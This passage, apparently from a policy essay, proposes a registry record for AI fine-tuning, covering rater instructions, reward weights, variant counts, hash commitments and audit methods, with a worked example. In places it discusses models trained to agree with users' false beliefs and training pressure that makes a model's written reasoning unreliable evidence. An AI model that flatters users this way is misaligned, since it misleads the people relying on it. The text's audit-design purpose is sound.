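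AI already has one small gate. Arena publishes an early score only after the developer promises to release the identical model. Arena can insist on this because developers want a place on its leaderboard, but it also earns money from them, which gives it a reason not to ask for much more.

An authority can send notices without a gatekeeper, as long as it knows who is late. The AI Office's formal requests of August 2026 show that it can send such notices, and publishing a list of recipients would add the pressure that the FDA's letters now carry. Public rankings look less promising without a legal duty to disclose. The European ranking of trial sponsors covered results that the rules already required, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores mostly voluntary disclosures. Several large developers, including Meta and OpenAI, lost points between 2024 and 2025, though changes to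 the indicators may explain some of the losses.

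## What a fine-tuning record would have to contain

A gate or a notice works only if the rule behind it defines exactly what a developer must disclose. A duty to disclose "fine-tuning" in general would produce general answers like those developers have filed in California. The fields should cover what an auditor has to find out: what the developer trained the model to do, whose judgment decided which answers were better, what signal carried that judgment into training, how many versions the developer tried, and what it changed after seeing results.

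| Field | What it reveals | When the developer files it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour targets | Whether a trait is intended or a fault | Before training | Public |
| Rater instructions and rater pool | Whose preferences the reward model learned, and which trade-offs raters had to make | Before rating starts, and at each revision | Auditor |
| Source of AI feedback | Which model judged answers or wrote examples, and on what instructions | Before training | Public: the model's name and its share of judgments. Auditor: the instructions |
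| Reward signals and weights | Which aim wins when two conflict | Before training, and at each change | Auditor |
| What penalties covered | Whether the model's written reasoning is still good evidence | Before training, then samples from the run | Public: whether reasoning was covered. Auditor: the samples |
| Variants trained | How much selection and luck lie behind a score | Before the release tests | Public |
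| Planned tests and release thresholds | Whether a bad result has disappeared | Before training, in final form before the tests | Public, except hazardous details |
| Deviations | What changed, and whether results were known by then | Within days of the change | Public: a summary. Auditor: the full reasons |

A regulator could open any of these fields. The auditor would also need the starting model, the data and the training settings, because some hidden traits do not show up in the data alone.

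The behaviour target should be specific enough for a test to show whether the model missed it. "Agrees with users' false statements no more often than the current version" meets this standard, but "helpful and safe" could describe any chatbot. Rater instructions should be dated because a developer can change them between training and testing, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If a model replaced the raters, the auditor should know whether it shares an origin with the model being trained, because traits pass most easily between such models.

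The record would have to state reward weights exactly. In the invented example of frank and flattering answers, training switched from favoring one to favoring the other at a feedback weight of one third. If the developer had filed a range of 0.2 to 0.4, the auditor could not have told which kind of answer training favored.

For penalties, the auditor needs a random sample of the text that the penalty process actually received, since a statement of intent would not have revealed Google's accident. The sample can be small. If training pressure reaches the reasoning in 8% of episodes, roughly the rate for Claude Mythos Preview, the chance that 50 random episodes include at least one affected case is

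1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 98%

The count of variants needs a definition, or developers will choose their own. A workable definition would include every fine-tuned version that the developer scored on at least one of its release tests. Small experiments that never reached those tests could go in a separate total.

### What earlier proposals ask for

Several papers have already proposed parts of such a record. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-part document that a developer keeps updating while a system is in use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists details of preference training that could indicate risks. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for the most capable models. *STREAM (ChemBio)*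 (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities.

| Field | Gilbert and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour targets | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Rater instructions and pool | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Source of AI feedback | No | No | No | No |
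| Reward signals and weights | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| What penalties covered | No | No | No | No |
| Variants trained | Partly | No | No | No |
| Planned tests and thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Deviations | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Reward Reports come closest to documenting the training signal. Developers must explain whether they combined several reward terms and how they chose the scaling, and list known cases of reward gaming in similar systems. They must also name events that would trigger a new report and keep a changelog that explains each change. Gilbert and colleagues prepared an example for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot with help from its designers. But developers maintain their own reports, so nothing stops them from rewriting old entries.

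Casper and colleagues focus most on human judgment. They ask how the developer selected and trained its raters, how it chose the examples they saw, how consistent the raters were, and whether the reward model treats disagreement among them as noise. They don't ask for filing dates or a count of discarded versions.

The registry proposal has the strongest enforcement. Developers would register before deployment and confirm or update their entries twice a year. Governments could fine developers a share of turnover, and businesses could use a qualifying model only if it was registered. But the fields mostly describe scale, such as computing power to within 10% and the amount of training data to within 5%. McKernon and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes far less computing than the first stage of training, yet can change behaviour disproportionately. They would also let a developer maintain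 details for only the most capable models in a family, which could leave out a model that differs from the others only in its fine-tuning.

STREAM is the most precise about tests. A developer gets full marks only if it states which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, whether it set them before testing, and exactly which version it tested. The developer must also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. A similar rule for behaviour tests would have revealed the doubts OpenAI's testers had about the April 2025 update. STREAM does not cover how the developer trained the model.

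### Public, auditor and regulator

McKernon and colleagues would let the public look up only whether a model was registered and would keep the rest of the registry confidential. That protects trade secrets, but it would leave outsiders almost nothing to check. The public tier should therefore also include any information of little use to competitors, such as the number of variants, the release thresholds and a summary of each deviation.

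STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous or proprietary details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party confirms this in the report. A fine-tuning record should use the same method, but the auditor should also publish a judgment on whether the withheld fields are consistent with the public ones. The developer should not have the kind of veto over that judgment that Anthropic had over METR's review.

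### What a hash can prove

A developer can keep a plan secret and still fix its contents on a certain date by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same characters, while changing one comma gives an unrelated set. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

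The developer writes its plan, adds a long random number and computes a hash of both. It sends only the hash to the registry, which publishes it with the date. Months later, the developer gives the auditor the plan and the random number. The auditor recomputes the hash, and if it matches, the plan existed in exactly that form by the published date.

Cryptographers call such a commitment binding if its maker cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the value until its maker opens it. The random number keeps the value hidden. Without it, a rival could take a sealed entry that contained only the number of variants, hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which hash matched.

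A hash tree lets a developer reveal one field and keep the others hidden. The developer hashes each field, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applies this to a whole training run. The trainer stores the data, the settings and the order of the examples in a hash tree and signs the root, and a verifier can later ask for any part.

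A hash does not contain a date, so someone other than the developer must record when they received it. It also cannot show that the plan was honest or that the developer followed it.

A hash also does not show that a plan was the only one. A developer could submit hashes of ten plans and reveal whichever plan fits the outcome. The registry would have to accept only one plan per release, publish every later amendment, and treat a plan as missing if the developer cannot or will not reveal it.

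### Proving what a model was trained on

A matching hash shows that a developer has not altered its list of training data since filing it, but not that the listed data produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that it did. The developer gives an auditor its data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor repeats a few segments of the training run and applies tests that need less computation to the rest, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

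The main low-compute test checks whether a developer trained a model on particular passages when it says it did. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well compared with text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on passages supposedly used just before it was saved, the developer probably did not use them then. Running the tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

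Choi and colleagues also derive the order of the training data from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing a single example changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily make up a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

Undeclared data are harder to detect, because an auditor cannot test for passages that nobody has listed. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the memory test missed extra data in one training segment even when it increased that segment's data by half. The model's weights did move suspiciously far during the segment, and repeating that part of the training confirmed the discrepancy. But modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

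An auditor who repeats a random sample of a run's segments is more likely to repeat an affected one if the developer added data in many segments than in a few. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the auditor repeats five. If the developer added data in 40 of them, the auditor has a 93% chance of repeating at least one affected segment. If the developer added data in only two, the chance is about 10%.

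The gap is larger for preference training. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training answers during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. It should suit direct preference optimization better, because the comparisons exist before training starts.

The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights, or to a computer that has it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor would hold only hashes of the records. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar combination of sealed records and selective reruns to outsourced fine-tuning.

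With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer doesn't have to show anyone the data. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the computation. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs that took under a second per training step, but for a network with only 10 million adjustable numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled models with up to 13 billion, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation.

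For the slowest of their models, proving one step on one example took 249 seconds, after another 554 seconds to compute the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds. At that speed, a run of 30,000 examples would need about nine months on one graphics processor:

30,000 × (249 + 554) seconds ≈ 279 days

*Training Witnesses* (2026) concludes that step-by-step proofs are usually too slow to be practical and notes that each existing method suits only particular kinds of training.

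Researchers have therefore begun to work on proofs of narrower claims. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation this takes does not grow with the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops this approach for language models. Such a proof could stop a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another model, but it does not show how the model reached the score. With ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from that data. Auditors can then query both while they stay hidden.

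None of these methods can show what the raters were told or how many finished versions the developer threw away. Choi and colleagues deliberately let a developer vary the random seed so that it can run several experiments on the same data. For this information, an auditor still depends on records made at the time and on penalties for false ones.

### One release from filing to deviation

A hypothetical developer fine-tunes a chatbot for health questions and makes its first filing on 2 March. The public part of the filing gives the target and the release test. The target is for the model to correct users' false medical beliefs. The test has 1,000 questions in which a user states a false belief, and the developer will not release the model if it goes along with the user on more than 8% of them. The rater instructions and reward weights stay sealed, but the registry publishes their hash. Every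 night, the training software sends the registry a hash of that day's log.

In its second filing, on 4 May, the developer reports 31 variants and identifies the one it has chosen. A week later it announces that this variant agreed with 78 of the 1,000 false beliefs, or 7.8%, and plans to release it on 25 May.

The auditor now opens the sealed fields and the logs. All the hashes match, so nobody has edited the files since they were submitted. A program compares the filings with the logs and flags the differences.

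| Item | Filings | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of accuracy signal | 0.60 | 0.45 from 9 April |
| Weight of raters' preferences | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight of safety signal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight of user approval | None | 0.15 from 9 April |
| Variants that took the release test | 1 | 9 |

To see whether the new weights matter, the auditor scores a sample of answers with each signal. Correcting a false belief earns one point more than going along with it for accuracy, one point less from the raters' reward model and two points less for user approval. Safety scores are equal. Under the filed weights, correction leads by

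0.60 × 1 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

and under the weights actually used it trails:

0.45 × 1 − 0.30 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = −0.15

From 9 April, then, the training rewarded the opposite of the published target.

The auditor also repeats the release test with 4,000 new questions. The model goes along with 368 false beliefs, or 9.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3% to 10.1%. The earlier pass is easy to explain. A model with a true rate of 9.2% has about a 10% chance of passing a single test of 1,000 questions. If nine equally poor versions take it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

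1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because all nine answered the same questions and so shared some of their luck.

The registry sends a notice that lists the two undeclared changes and gives the developer 30 days to file them. Until then it withholds the receipt the model needs for release. The developer replies that an engineer added the approval signal because early users found the answers cold. That may well be true, and the company would have broken no disclosure rule if it had filed the change on 9 April. But the model would still have failed the auditor's test, and the company would have had to retrain it or explain publicly why it was dropping its own threshold.

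The hashes would not have exposed a developer that kept a false log from the first day. To detect that, someone would have to repeat part of the run, or an employee would have to report it.

### Paperwork, gaming and vague entries

Developers already have most of what the record would contain, because they must write instructions for raters and set reward weights to train a model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Most of the burden would come from frequent updates. For these, a developer could file only the fields that had changed, and would file whenever it changed a reward signal, its weight, the rater instructions or the source of feedback. This rule would have covered OpenAI's April 2025 update.

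A more serious problem is that developers could game the tests. A developer that publishes its release test in advance can train the model to pass it, so the public entry should state the behaviour being tested and the threshold for passing, while the auditor keeps questions the developer hasn't seen. A developer could also plan 200 tests and advertise only the ten best results, so it should have to report the result of every test that can block a release.

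Leaving out variants is the easiest way to cheat, but computing bills provide a check. If the invented developer's runs each used 400 processor-hours, its 31 declared variants would account for 12,400 hours. A bill for 16,000 hours would leave 3,600 unexplained, enough for nine more variants. Crashed runs or small experiments may have used some of that time, so the gap would justify asking questions but would not prove concealment.

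Vague entries weakened the early trial registry, and McKernon and colleagues expect similar trouble with descriptions of a model's architecture, because officials would struggle to check them. STREAM addresses vagueness with narrower questions. Its designers chose to ask whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key, for example, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. They also had five people grade two real model reports with a draft of the standard, and clarified its wording in response.

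A registry could test its form in the same way, by giving two experts the same entries and training logs and asking each whether the developers had kept to their plans. If the experts often disagreed, the form would need narrower questions. Software can reject a blank field or a range where the form requires a number, but it will not catch an answer so general that it is true of every chatbot. The entries therefore have to be read by a person with the authority to send them back.
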